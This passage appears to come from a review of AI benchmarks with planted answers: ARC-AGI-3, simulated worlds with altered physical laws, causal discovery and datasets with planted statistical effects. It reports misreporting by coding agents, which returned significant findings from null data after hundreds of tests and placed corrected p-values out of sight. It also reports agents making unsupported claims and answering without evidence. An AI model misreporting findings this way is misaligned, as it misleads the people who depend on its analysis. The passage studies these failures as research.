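The human testers remembered their own earlier thoughts, so the adapter matches their conditions more closely. With the Standard harness, outsiders can read everything the model carries forward, and no company's software gives its model an edge. The choice between them affects the ranking. According to Faisal, Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the Standard harness with 81.2%, while ARC Prize lists that model's best score as 97.7%, behind GPT-6.2's 100%.

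### Custom programs

Neither condition lets a model run code in a workspace built by outsiders. Zeng and colleagues tested the effect of adding one. In their harness, the model writes the game's rules as a program and checks the program against every move so far. It then uses the program to search for a plan and follows that plan until a prediction fails. The search uses no game actions, which is a large advantage when the score counts only moves.

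On the 25 public games, four model configurations scored 1.2% to 20.2% in the basic harness, 45.4% to 62.3% in their makers' coding tools, and 86.1% to 99.2% in the custom harness. On the ten longest games, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 72.9% to 58.8% when it had to describe the rules in prose instead of code.

The Foundation gives no weight to scores on public games, because anyone can prepare for them. To show this, it released a script that scores 100% by replaying human moves. It also argued at launch that custom harnesses fail to carry over to new games. Its example, a harness that Duke University researchers developed on three games, raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of tr87 but left it at 0% on bp35. However, tr87 was not one of the three development games, so the harness did carry over to one new game.

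Later evidence also suggests that purpose-built systems can generalise, at least to other games of this kind. With GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, the harness built by Zeng and colleagues won all 21 public games of DiG-bench, while the basic harness won 19. In the Foundation's 2026 competition, which uses secret games, the winning team scored 72.56%.

### Why the difficulty did not last

Model scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to 99.9% in just over five months, and to 100% in less than eight. ARC-AGI-1 had lasted about five years. Calibration on people could not have predicted this, because it measures only how hard the games are for people. It also limited the games' difficulty, because the Foundation kept only those that ordinary people could finish in about 20 minutes.

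The Foundation had expected models to use more actions than people even after learning to win, because it thought models would need to explore far more. With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort instead used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize now describes the pattern as almost binary, in that a frontier model generally plays about as efficiently as people once it understands a game. The human baseline leaves out testers who failed the level, so including them would favour Astra even more.

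Keeping the games secret protects against memorised solutions but not against training on many similar games. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that models were trained on many tasks similar to those in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. The published ARC-AGI-3 scores can't show how much this kind of training contributed to them.

The Foundation calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but says it is not claiming that Astra is artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

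ARC-AGI-3 has no difficulty setting to raise, so the Foundation is building a new test, ARC-AGI-4, for early 2027. A test with adjustable difficulty can stay hard for models after they do well on one calibrated to humans. GPT-6.1 Sol scores 96.4% on ARC-AGI-3 but failed nearly all of Lorup's 20-batch coin campaigns. However, those campaigns mainly strained its planning and memory, whereas ARC-AGI-3 was meant to test whether a system can make sense of an unfamiliar game.

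## Simulated worlds with invented laws

In the simulated worlds below, the planted answer is a law of nature, such as a formula for how strongly two bodies attract each other, rather than the way to win a game, as in ARC-AGI-3. An agent has to find the law by experiment. Designers alter the real laws because a model that has read a physics textbook could state Newton's law of gravity without running any experiments. If attraction falls with distance r as 1/r^1.5 instead of 1/r², a model that recalls the textbook law will predict half the true force when the distance grows fourfold.

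### One episode with an invented force

Suppose a designer fixes a heavy body in place and makes a small probe accelerate towards it at 0.8/r^1.5. The agent doesn't know this formula, but it can release the probe at any distance r and measure how far it moves, with an error of about 5%.

1. The agent chooses an experiment. It releases the probe from rest at distances 4 and 16 and asks how far it has moved after one second.
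2. It reads the data. The probe moved 0.0515 in the first case and 0.0061 in the second, a ratio of 8.4. A 1/r force would give a ratio of 4 and a 1/r² force a ratio of 16, so the noise can't explain either.
3. It proposes a law. A 1/r^1.5 force gives a ratio of 8, which fits. But a 1/r force that also halves with every 12 units of distance gives 4 × 2 = 8 as well.
4. It looks for an experiment that separates the two. At distance 64, the first law predicts that the probe moves 0.078 in ten seconds, and the second predicts 0.0098. The reading is 0.080, which supports the first.
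5. It commits. The agent submits the law as a short program with an explanation, and the verifier runs the program on starting positions that the agent has not seen.

An agent that had committed after the third step could have chosen the wrong law, even though it fitted all the data.

### From altered equations to whole worlds

In DiscoveryWorld (2024), agents use scientific instruments in a simulated grid world. NewtonBench (2025) alters familiar physics equations, for example by changing 1/r² to 1/r^1.5, and has agents recover the altered versions by choosing inputs and reading the results. *PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) controls how much prior knowledge the agent receives. An agent that knows its numbers describe a pendulum may recall the formula, while one that sees only unlabelled inputs has to infer it.

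DiscoverPhysics, from 2026, has 22 simulated worlds, half of them private. Some contain hidden particles, an extra dimension or a force that periodically reverses direction. The agent has up to 16 rounds of experiments, and the positions it sees have 5% noise. It submits a program and an explanation. A run passes only if the program's normalised error on new trajectories is below 0.1 and a judge model, Claude Opus 4.6, gives the explanation at least 0.9 out of 1 under a rubric written for that world.

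Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26% of the worlds on a single attempt and 50% within five attempts. GPT-5.5 passed 22% on a single attempt and 36% within five. GPT-5.5 predicted trajectories more accurately, but its explanations scored no better. Newer models have since replaced both.

Two runs by Claude Opus 4.7 in the world with the reversing force show how much the choice of experiment matters. In one, the model measured over long times, saw the velocities oscillate and found the law in four rounds. In the other, it guessed a 1/r force and then measured over shorter and shorter times, which were too short to reveal the reversal.

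The harness also has a large effect. In *EvoSCM*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 keep several competing causal models, record what each one predicted before every experiment, and revise those that failed. It then passed 56% of DiscoverPhysics worlds on one attempt, up from 7%. Much of the model's earlier failure therefore came from how it managed its hypotheses.

*Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) points out that a new seed changes only the noise in a DiscoverPhysics world, not the law. Therefore, only the private worlds protect against contamination, as the secret games do in ARC-AGI-3.

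### Variants of published formulas

In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced SciLaws-Bench, a set of 118 problems based on published science from six disciplines. In one setting, models try to improve on published formulas using real data. In the other, AI agents altered each formula, for example by adding a term to a law for how earthquake shaking fades with distance. A simulator produces data from the altered formula, with constants and noise fitted to real measurements. The tested model starts with no data and has a limited number of queries.

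Huang and colleagues tested how much memory could help by giving models only a description of the input and output variables and asking for the published formula. All fourteen models reproduced the formula for 11 of the 118 problems, and none reproduced it for 46.

In the simulated setting, a judge model gives 0.5 for recovering the published formula, 0.75 for also finding most of the added terms, and 1 for the complete altered law. GPT-6 averaged 72%, Claude Opus 5.5 59% and GPT-5.5 58%, while the other eleven models averaged between 33% and 52%. A model that found only the published formula every time would score 50%, so an average near 50% is weak evidence of discovery, though a mix of complete successes and complete failures could also produce it.

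Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *SCIGAME*, built each of 44 problems twice, once with the original law and once with an altered version. Twenty problems use classical laws, and 24 use relations from papers published between April and September 2026, to limit what models could have memorised. Under the strict standard, a submission has to match the true formula exactly. With four preset observations, nine models averaged 59% on the classical laws and 0% on their altered versions. For the recent papers, they averaged 21% on the original relations and 9% on the altered versions.

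The researchers conclude that familiar laws hold models back when the evidence contradicts them. But part of the drop probably occurs because four observations rarely single out an unfamiliar formula, whereas a model can recall a familiar one. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026), which tests whether agents abandon prior beliefs in synthetic universes, warns that a failure isn't evidence that an agent is holding on to a prior belief if the observations can't distinguish between the competing laws.

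Another SciGame result counts against stubbornness as the main explanation. In one setting, the models received both formulas and had to find out which applied. On the recent papers, GPT-6 Astra made accurate predictions in over 95% of these episodes after a single experiment, whether or not the law was altered. It readily used an unfamiliar law once it was given the formula, so its main difficulty was finding the formula.

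Some models did better when they chose their own experiments, and others did worse. On altered laws from the recent papers, GPT-6 Astra's success rate rose from 10% with preset observations to 17%, while GPT-5.6 Terra's fell from 8% to 1%.

### Exploration without a task

In the benchmarks above, the agent is told that there is a law to find. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes this hint. Its framework, LongChang, lets a model explore a room of balls and boxes for up to 100 turns. The model can push, throw and hold objects and build its own measuring devices. One of the 15 scenes has ordinary physics, and each of the others has one altered law.

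A report counts as a discovery only if a judge model, GPT-6.1 Sol, finds that it states the law correctly and that recorded experiments support all its claims. The table shows three of the 12 models tested.

| Model | Law correct | Claims supported | Both (discovery) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.0% | 97.6% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0% | 19.0% | 0% |

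GPT-6 Astra was the only model to make any discoveries, doing so in 7 of 42 runs (16.7%). Claude Opus 5 named the altered law almost as often, but none of its reports passed the check on evidence. This check is strict, since a single overstated claim can make a report fail even if its law is correct. It is also easy to pass by claiming little, because a report of ordinary observations can count as supported. The two columns are therefore informative mainly when read together.

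In one scene that illustrates the check, a red ball and a blue ball changed colours when they collided and changed back when they collided again. Either the balls were swapping colours or each was flipping between red and blue. GPT-6 Astra then collided two red balls, which would stay red if they swap and turn blue if they flip. They stayed red, so the balls swap colours.

In another scene, a red ball drifts north unless the player has recently pushed or thrown something. When the ball started moving, GPT-6 Astra dropped its planned test to investigate. Gemini 3.7 Flash encountered similar behaviour but continued with its plan.

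GPT-6 Astra's discovery rate rose to 28.6% when Yang and colleagues told it to look for a law and gave it a clue about the scene. The rate fell to 4.8% when the model couldn't build devices. Raising the turn limit from 100 to 500 didn't help, because the model stopped after about 40 turns either way. In the scene with ordinary physics, the judge rejected 36% of the 12 models' reports for claiming an altered law or giving an unsupported explanation.

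### Finding causes with few interventions

A planted law can also be a network of causes. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, September 2026) tests whether agents can recover such a network. The generator draws arrows between four to seven variables and makes each variable a weighted sum of its causes plus noise. The agent sees a small sample of data and can then make a few interventions, each of which sets one variable to a chosen value and shows how the others respond.

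Interventions are necessary because observational data often can't show which way an arrow points. If A and B rise and fall together, A may cause B or B may cause A. For each instance, the designers computed the smallest number of interventions that determines every direction, and the budget is never below that number.

The main score, F1, combines precision (the share of submitted arrows that are right) with recall (the share of true arrows that the agent found).

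| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC algorithm with a simple rule for interventions | 66.9% | 32.8% | 42.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.0% | 29.6% | 31.7% |
| Random arrows | 35.0% | 25.0% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.3% | 19.3% | 22.9% |

The PC algorithm, which long predates language models, removes the link between two variables if they are unrelated once other variables are held constant. It then works out the directions of as many remaining links as it can. It submitted few arrows, but most were right, while the language models guessed more freely.

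The comparison favours the algorithm in two ways. The generator meets PC's assumptions, such as having no hidden causes. The models also had to read the raw numbers and could not write code, whereas an agent with a workspace could run PC. Deb and colleagues call their results a calibration report, and they tested neither GPT-6 nor any Claude 5 model.

Random arrows score high because the generator produces densely linked networks. On the easiest level, it links five of the six possible pairs of variables, so a random arrow is often correct. In a trial with fewer links per network, random arrows scored 16.9%.

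### One force under two names

A hidden law is a fair target only if the permitted experiments can distinguish it from other possible laws. *LLM-IDEA* (Shetty and Braga-Neto, 2026) audited the 11 public worlds of DiscoverPhysics in October and found two where they cannot.

In a two-dimensional world, ordinary gravity falls as 1/r. For the two faulty worlds, the designers replaced the equation behind this force with one that contains a fractional Laplacian, an operator with an adjustable number α. The resulting force is proportional to

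1 / r^(3 − 2α)

Each value of α corresponds to exactly one power law, and vice versa: α = 1 gives the ordinary 1/r force, α = 0.75 gives 1/r^1.5, and α = 0.5 gives 1/r². In simulation, the two descriptions produce forces that agree to about 2 parts in 10^16, the limit of the computer's rounding. The rubrics nevertheless reserve top marks for explanations that name the fractional operator and put an ordinary power law in a lower band. No experiment can distinguish the two descriptions, so an agent can earn full marks only by guessing which one the designers used.

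One of the two rubrics also contradicts its simulation. The simulation uses α = 0.5, so the force falls as 1/r², faster than ordinary gravity in two dimensions. The rubric describes a force that "decays more slowly", and the displayed law gives α as 0.75, which would also make the force fall faster than ordinary gravity.

An agent can therefore lose marks for a correct answer. In one published run, Qwen3.5-397B submitted a 1/r² force whose prediction error was 0.0005, far below the limit of 0.1. The judge gave the model's explanation 0.5, partly because it did not mention the slower decay.

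The table groups the public worlds by whether the permitted experiments can settle every claim needed for top marks. The last column counts cases in which a model predicted trajectories accurately. Each case is one model's average over five runs in one world.

| Can experiments settle the claims? | Worlds | Accurate cases that failed on explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No | fractional, circle | 15 of 15 |
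| Only with well-chosen experiments | gravity, Yukawa, extra dimensions | 14 of 22 |
| Yes, even with the default experiment | Hubble, ether, oscillator, Coulomb, dark matter | 5 of 9 |
| Check unfinished | three species | 0 of 1 |

Shetty and Braga-Neto calculate that a difference as large as that between 15 of 15 and 5 of 9 would arise by chance about 1.2% of the time. The calculation treats the cases as independent, but all 15 come from two worlds and many probably share a model. The algebra is much stronger evidence for the fault than this comparison. The audit also shows that low scores alone don't show that a world is faulty. No model averaged above 0.56 for explaining the dark-matter world, although experiments can settle its law.

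The designers of DiscoverPhysics do not appear to have published a reply as of early December 2026. In November, *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) still reported scores on all 11 public worlds using the official scripts.

### Finding such faults before release

A designer can check a rubric without testing any model, by following the steps of the audit:

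1. List every claim that an answer must contain to earn top marks.
2. For a claim about a number, calculate how precisely the permitted experiments can measure it. In the extra-dimensions world, the size of the hidden dimension has to be right to within 0.30. The default experiment leaves an uncertainty of 1.19, but the best permitted one reduces it to 0.026.
3. For a claim that one mechanism is at work and not another, fit the rival mechanism to simulated data from many permitted experiments. The audit used 65. If the rival always fits to within the noise, the experiments can't support the claim.
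4. If the rival fits perfectly, look for an algebraic proof that the two are the same.

In the third step, a rival law with more adjustable constants can fit better only because it is more flexible. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* therefore penalises extra constants before comparing laws. Its check of its simulated universes was still incomplete when the paper came out.

Different sets of constants can also produce identical behavior. In a standard model of a charging capacitor, the charge x changes at the rate (c0 − x/c1)/c2, where c0 is the supply voltage, c1 the capacitance and c2 the resistance. Doubling c0 and c2 while halving c1 leaves this rate unchanged for every x, so no measurement of the charge can determine the three constants separately.

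A computer can find such combinations with a sensitivity matrix, which records how much each observation changes when each constant changes slightly. If some combined change in the constants leaves every observation the same, the data can't determine that combination. The program then has to check whether the change would affect the observations in any other permitted experiment. Shetty and Braga-Neto found that the first set of data could determine the constants of 60 of 62 systems of equations from a collection called ODEBench. One of the remaining two needed one extra experiment. The other was the circuit, and no permitted experiment could determine all of its constants.

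However, looking only at small changes can mislead. If the prediction is b³x² and the true b is 0, a tiny change in b has almost no effect at any x, so the matrix makes it look as if observations can't determine b, even though any other value of b gives a different prediction. The program therefore has to repeat the calculation at nearby values.

Like Lorup's tests for shortcuts, the method can only compare mechanisms that somebody has listed. Expert review can catch other faults. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, physicists repaired some faulty questions by adding a missing condition. In DiscoverPhysics, a repair could be as simple as accepting either name for the force and correcting the sentence about its decay.

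### Scoring a discovered law

Scoring agents on their predictions needs no judge and gives equivalent statements of a law the same score, but a wrong law can predict well in the conditions tested. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026) describes a DiscoverPhysics agent that reproduced every held-out trajectory to within the noise but named the wrong force law. It had experimented only in conditions where the right and wrong mechanisms give the same results, and the test trajectories covered only those conditions.

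Flexible formulas can fit data well without being scientifically valid. On the real data in SciLaws-Bench, the better-fitting of two submissions was the more scientifically valid in only 54% of comparisons, counting ties in validity as half. On one nuclear-physics problem, a model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that doesn't exist.

Comparing formulas is stricter. GPT-6 Astra's most common failure in SciGame, at 48%, was not recovering the exact equation, and the researchers note that powerful models tend to fit polynomials instead of looking for a physical law. An exact match rules out such approximations, but the verifier has to recognise algebraically equivalent formulas and shouldn't require constants that the data can't determine.

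Only people or judge models can grade an explanation in words. Judge models can be reliable. On 135 sampled items, the judge of formula structure in SciLaws-Bench agreed with the majority of five experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. In SciGame, GPT-6 Astra graded every model's explanations, including its own, which risks bias. On altered laws from recent papers, it gave its own explanations an average of 0.99 out of 1, although it found the exact formula only 17% of the time. Self-grading may have inflated that score, but the rubric also gives credit for describing how the inputs affect the result, which doesn't require the exact formula.

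Some designers also ask the agent for the mechanism behind a law. On the MechBench benchmark, an agent built on GPT-5.6 Sol recovered the law in 35% of cases and the mechanism in 14%, according to 机器之心's *清华大学AI4S研究新进展* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press. This gap shows a lack of understanding only if the observations are enough to identify each mechanism.

LongChang avoids the problem because its judge accepts any mechanism that makes the same observable predictions as the planted law in every permitted experiment. Under that rule, a plain power law with the right exponent would earn full marks in both faulty DiscoverPhysics worlds.

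## Datasets with planted effects

Agents in the simulated worlds above could run their own experiments, but analysts more often receive a finished dataset and have to work out what it contains. A designer can test an AI analyst on this task by choosing which relationships to plant in the dataset.

The designer plants an effect in simulated data by adding it to the outcome, as with the five extra points for treated patients in the earlier example. In real data, the designer can replace the outcome column with one calculated from the other columns plus random noise.

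A designer can remove an effect by shuffling a column. Suppose a table lists 2,000 people, half of whom received job training, and shows who later found work. If the designer shuffles the training column, the table still lists 1,000 trained people and as many people in work as before, but any remaining link between training and work is due to chance. Relationships among the other columns, such as the one between age and earnings, don't change. Shuffling every column separately removes those too, but can produce implausible records, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience.

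As with the paired logic formulas, a good test needs datasets both with and without planted effects, because an analyst who always reports an effect would find every planted one.

### What an ideal analyst can find

The false-positive rate is the share of datasets without an effect in which the analyst reports one. Power is the share of datasets with an effect in which the analyst detects it. For a list of claims, precision is again the share that are true, and recall is the share of planted effects the analyst finds.

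Suppose a designer simulates a trial with 400 people per arm and adds 0.19 standard deviations to the outcome of everyone in the treated arm. The difference between the arms' average outcomes varies by chance, with a standard error of √(1/400 + 1/400), or about 0.071 standard deviations. By convention, an analyst reports an effect if the difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here is 0.139 standard deviations. This happens in 5% of datasets without an effect and about 77% of datasets with the planted effect.

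So even an ideal analyst, who knows in advance which comparison to make, misses this effect in 23 of 100 datasets. An agent that finds it in 60 is 17 short of the ideal analyst's 77. With 1,000 people per arm, the ideal analyst finds the same effect 99% of the time, so nearly all of an agent's misses are due to its own errors. An agent can outperform the ideal analyst only by accepting weaker evidence, which raises its false-positive rate.

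Precision also depends on how often the designer plants an effect. If 20 of 100 such datasets contain one, the ideal analyst finds about 15 of them and reports about four false effects in the other 80, for a precision of 79%. An analyst who reported all 20 effects but also claimed one in half of the other 80 datasets would have a precision of 33%.

### Asking for a finding when there is none

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, simulated 100 trials of an imaginary employment programme that had no effect on any outcome. Each trial had 2,000 participants, half in the programme, and nine outcomes measured after 6 and 12 months. They prompted a coding agent for one "compelling, defensible finding" and let it choose the outcome, the participants to include and the exact regression.

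The agents usually returned a significant result, meaning a p-value of at most 0.05. (The p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme if there is no effect.) GPT-6 Luna, a weaker OpenAI model, returned a significant result for 97 of the 99 datasets on which its code ran. The rate was 88% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 74% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 54% for Claude Opus 5.5. An analyst who fixed one comparison in advance would get a significant result about 5% of the time.

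The problem was that the agents looked at many results before choosing one, not that their statistical methods were faulty. On new datasets without an effect, programs that Luna had written gave significant results 4.1 to 5.9% of the time, close to the expected 5%. But if the 18 simplest comparisons were independent, at least one would be significant in 60% of such datasets (1 − 0.95^18), and an agent can also try subgroups and different regressions. By their own count, Sol, Sonnet and Opus typically ran more than 300 tests.

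These rates measure what agents do when someone asks for a finding, not how often they invent one unprompted. Sol, Sonnet and Opus also corrected nearly all of their significant results for the number of tests. However, the four models gave the corrected p-value in the opening of the report for only 7 to 25% of significant findings, so a hurried reader would usually have missed it.

Simulated data might provoke unusual behaviour, so Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the test on 102 datasets made from three published studies. For two randomised trials, they shuffled the treatment column. For an online survey, they added a column for a treatment that nobody had received. They also renamed the variables and changed the years to keep the model from recognising the studies. Luna reported a significant result in 99 of the 102 datasets.

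Their remedy relies on researchers being able to rerun an agent from the same starting point. They draw hundreds of random subsamples, each a tenth of the data, and have a fresh copy of the agent analyse each one. They then compare how often the agent chooses the original analysis on favourable subsamples, where that analysis looks at least as significant as it first did, with how often it does so on the rest. Luna chose it again on 10.1% of the favourable subsamples and 0.3% of the others. From these rates they calculate a multiplier for the reported p-value, typically about 19 when the agent chose the analysis again in both groups. A p-value of 0.01 then becomes about 0.19. With this correction, the false-positive rate fell to 5.1% on the simulated trials and 5.9% on the real data.

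To measure how much the correction reduces power, they planted a true effect on employment after 12 months, which also spilled over into three related outcomes. The table shows how often each approach gave a significant result.

| Planted effect on employment | Comparison fixed in advance | Luna's own p-value | Luna's p-value after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% by design | 98.0% | 2.0% |
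| 6.2 percentage points (0.13 standard deviations) | 78.8% | 100% | 49.5% |
| 9.6 percentage points (0.19 standard deviations) | 99.0% | 100% | 87.9% |

Luna's 100% detection rate is little evidence of power, because Luna also reported an effect in 98% of the datasets that had none. In 12 of the 99 datasets with the smaller effect, Luna reported on an outcome that the programme didn't change. The correction removes the false findings but also loses many true ones. It finds the smaller effect about 63% as often as the fixed comparison does.

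Agents may resist one kind of pressure and yield to another. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) assigned beliefs to AI agents to study how prior beliefs can bias data analysis. Gunsilius and colleagues reran its experiment on immigration and support for welfare, and with Claude Sonnet 4.6 the results again tended to match the assigned beliefs. With Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, no agent with a pro- or anti-immigration role reported a significant result in the direction of its role. But Luna also found a significant result in nearly every empty dataset.

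### Yes-or-no questions about shuffled data

In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) asked an agent a specific question about each of 11 datasets from published research, rather than asking it for a finding. One question was whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The agent, OpenAI's since-superseded GPT-5.2-Codex, answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). For each dataset, the researchers ran it 100 times on the original data and 100 times on copies in which they had shuffled every column separately. Every run included a change that shouldn't affect the answer, such as renaming the columns or opening the question with a strong opinion.

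On shuffled data, the average answer was between 7 and 32 for every dataset, so the agent usually leaned towards no. These results are much better than those of Gunsilius and colleagues, probably because the prompt asked one question and told the agent to answer no if evidence was lacking. The models and measures also differ, so the comparison is rough. The agent still sometimes gave a strong yes on shuffled data, either because it misunderstood statistical significance or because it ran several tests and relied on the lowest p-value.

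Rewolinski and colleagues accept a yes only if the average answer on the original data is reliably above 50 and the overlap between those answers and the ones on shuffled data is below 0.2, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical). For a question about gender and mortgage approval, the average was 53.5 and the overlap was 0.10. A question about class size and school results had a slightly higher average, 55.8, but the answers varied so widely that the overlap was 0.28.

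Five datasets met both conditions, the class-size data met only the first, and five met neither. Yet a single run could produce a yes for any of the 11. These results don't show that six of the effects are absent, since nobody knows the true answers for real data. The threshold is also a choice, and the class-size data would have passed at 0.3.

To test their method where the truth is known, they planted signals of adjustable strength. They fitted a regression to each dataset, used its predictions as the signal, and added noise until the signal explained a chosen share of the variation. The noise must have nine times the signal's variance for a share of 10%, and 99 times for 1%. The agent's answers generally became more positive as the signal grew, except on two datasets whose questions were about an effect in the opposite direction.

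### True claims that nobody planted

An agent that explores a large dataset may report a true effect that the designer did not list. Suppose the designer makes late deliveries lower customers' satisfaction and low satisfaction make them leave, and lists only the effect of late deliveries on leaving. An agent that reports the effect of satisfaction on leaving is right, but a verifier that compares claims with the list would mark it wrong.

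*Searching for What Matters* (2026) solves this problem by testing each claim on the model that generated the data. Its benchmark, OpenHypBench, has 15 tasks on census, e-commerce, education, finance and health data, with 351 planted mechanisms in total. In each task, the agent gets a table with 53 to 65 visible variables and one to ten million rows, and has to find what influences a given outcome, such as whether a customer leaves. The agent isn't told how many mechanisms there are.

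The designers took the names, types and value distributions of the variables from public datasets, but replaced the causes with new ones. Some mechanisms apply only beyond a threshold or only to certain people. Others reverse direction depending on another variable. The tables also contain decoys, which have no effect of their own but correlate with a real cause because both depend on a third variable.

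A claim might be that going more than 47 days without a purchase raises a customer's probability of leaving by six percentage points. To check this, the evaluator sets the variable to different values in the generating model, recalculates everything that depends on it, and compares the outcomes over 60,000 pairs of simulated cases. Changing a decoy variable doesn't change the outcome. The claim counts as true if the direction, conditions and form of the effect are right and its size is within 10% of the true one, so a true effect of six points allows claims from 5.4 to 6.6. A true claim that isn't on the list of planted effects improves precision but doesn't count towards recall.

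The table shows four of the nine methods tested. All the methods that use a language model ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, since superseded.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypAgent, the designers' own agent | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Claude Code | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Language model that cannot run code | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| PC algorithm | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

After accepting a claim, HypAgent subtracts the variation that the claim explains from the outcome and searches what is left, which helps it find weaker effects. The PC algorithm scored zero largely because it returns links between variables without the effect sizes and conditions that a claim needs.

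The language model without code recovered a third of the planted mechanisms from only summaries and 1,000 sample rows, so it may have used shortcuts. Claude Opus 4.8 had proposed the mechanisms after seeing the variable names, so a related model may be good at guessing them. Replacing the names with uninformative labels would show how much the names help. The designers note that future tests will need new mechanisms, because new rows, like new seeds in DiscoverPhysics, leave the answers unchanged.

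HypAgent missed 172 mechanisms. It overlooked the relevant variable in 53 cases, found the variable but described the wrong kind of effect in 87, and got the size of the effect wrong in 32. The task was easier with more planted mechanisms and harder with more variables. HypAgent's F1 rose from 0.47 with five mechanisms to about 0.63 with 50, and fell from 0.61 with 50 variables to 0.45 with 100.

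### Judging a hypothesis by its predictions

An explanation in ordinary words is harder to test by intervention, because it may not include any numbers. In *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms*, Xie, Long and colleagues (2026) judge such explanations by what they imply about conditions the agent has not seen.

MechHypoBench is a benchmark of 300 tasks that combine mechanisms from 244 papers with 150 unrelated real datasets. The designers turned each paper's explanation into a numerical model, matched its inputs to columns in a dataset, and used it to calculate a new outcome with added noise. The data therefore keep the uneven sampling of real measurements, while the designers know the mechanism that generated the outcome. They also replaced technical terms so that agents could not recall the paper.

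The agent writes a free-form hypothesis. A separate model, GPT-5.6 Terra, reads only the hypothesis and a list of comparisons between withheld conditions that differ in one factor. For each comparison, it judges whether the hypothesis implies that the outcome rises, falls or stays the same, and a program checks the judgment against the planted mechanism. A task counts as easy if a simple baseline that treats each factor separately gets one to three of ten comparisons wrong, and as hard if it gets six to ten wrong.

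| Hypothesis given to the interpreter | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Planted mechanism with its equations | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| Planted mechanism in words only | 87.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's hypotheses | 64.6% | 49.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5's hypotheses | 43.7% | 28.8% |
| Mismatched hypotheses | 38.1% | 39.9% |
| No hypothesis | 16.7% | 16.8% |

The second row is a fair ceiling for a hypothesis without numbers, so Sol's 49.3% on hard tasks should be compared with 82.9% rather than 100%. On hard tasks, Sonnet's hypotheses did worse than mismatched ones, but the scoring exaggerates its weakness because Xie and colleagues scored tasks without a valid answer as if there were no hypothesis. The general agents they tested each left between 11 and 86 of the 300 tasks without a valid answer.

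Agents also overlooked evidence in the data they had. When Xie and colleagues gave them summaries of how the outcome varied across the visible conditions, scores rose by 10 percentage points for both agents tested, although the summaries contained no new observations.

### Changing or withdrawing the evidence

An agent can also give the planted answer without using the data. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested this with 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in individual cells. For each question, they made three altered versions of the data:

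- One keeps the evidence intact but reorders the cells and genes and renames identifiers.
- One removes the evidence, for example by deleting the gene in question.
- One reverses the evidence, for example by moving a gene's activity to another cell type, so that a different option becomes correct.

A statistic chosen in advance confirmed that each edit had the intended effect. In one run, Zhang and Li deleted PECAM1, the gene that identifies endothelial cells (the cells that line blood vessels), and then asked the agent which gene identifies those cells. The agent noticed that PECAM1 was missing but still chose it as "the only option left", and the benchmark marked the answer correct.

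The last column of the table shows the share of runs in which the agent answered correctly on the original data, changed its answer or said the data were insufficient when the evidence was removed, and switched to the new answer when the evidence was reversed.

| Agent's model | Correct with data | Correct without data | Correct and responsive to the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 35% |
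| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 33% |

Haiku's lead is partly an artefact, because it often changed its answer after the evidence disappeared without saying that anything was missing. When Zhang and Li required agents to state explicitly that the data were insufficient, every agent's score fell to between 17 and 28%.

The three Claude models averaged 95% on the original data and 41% on the stricter measure. They followed the reversed evidence in only 61% of runs. Most runs that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict between the data and well-known biology, which could have been a reasonable ground for distrusting the data. The multiple-choice format also encourages this behaviour because an agent can rule out the other options. Adding an option for insufficient data more than halved the credit that Claude agents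 received for answers without evidence.

For ten of the questions, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, while accuracy with data barely changed, so the agents were able to do the analysis. The share of runs in which they followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. This strongly suggests that the agents had been relying on remembered biology over the data, although the codes also removed other clues that the names provide.

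Agents can also be too suspicious. *DISCERN* (2026) tests agents on real datasets with misleading patterns. Agents earned perfect scores in 60.8% of evaluations on vetting data, 34.2% on verifying analyses and 0.6% on proposing and revising hypotheses. Some of the lost marks came from rejecting sound data, so a test that plants faults, whether in data or as discrepancies between a paper and its code, also needs cases with nothing wrong.

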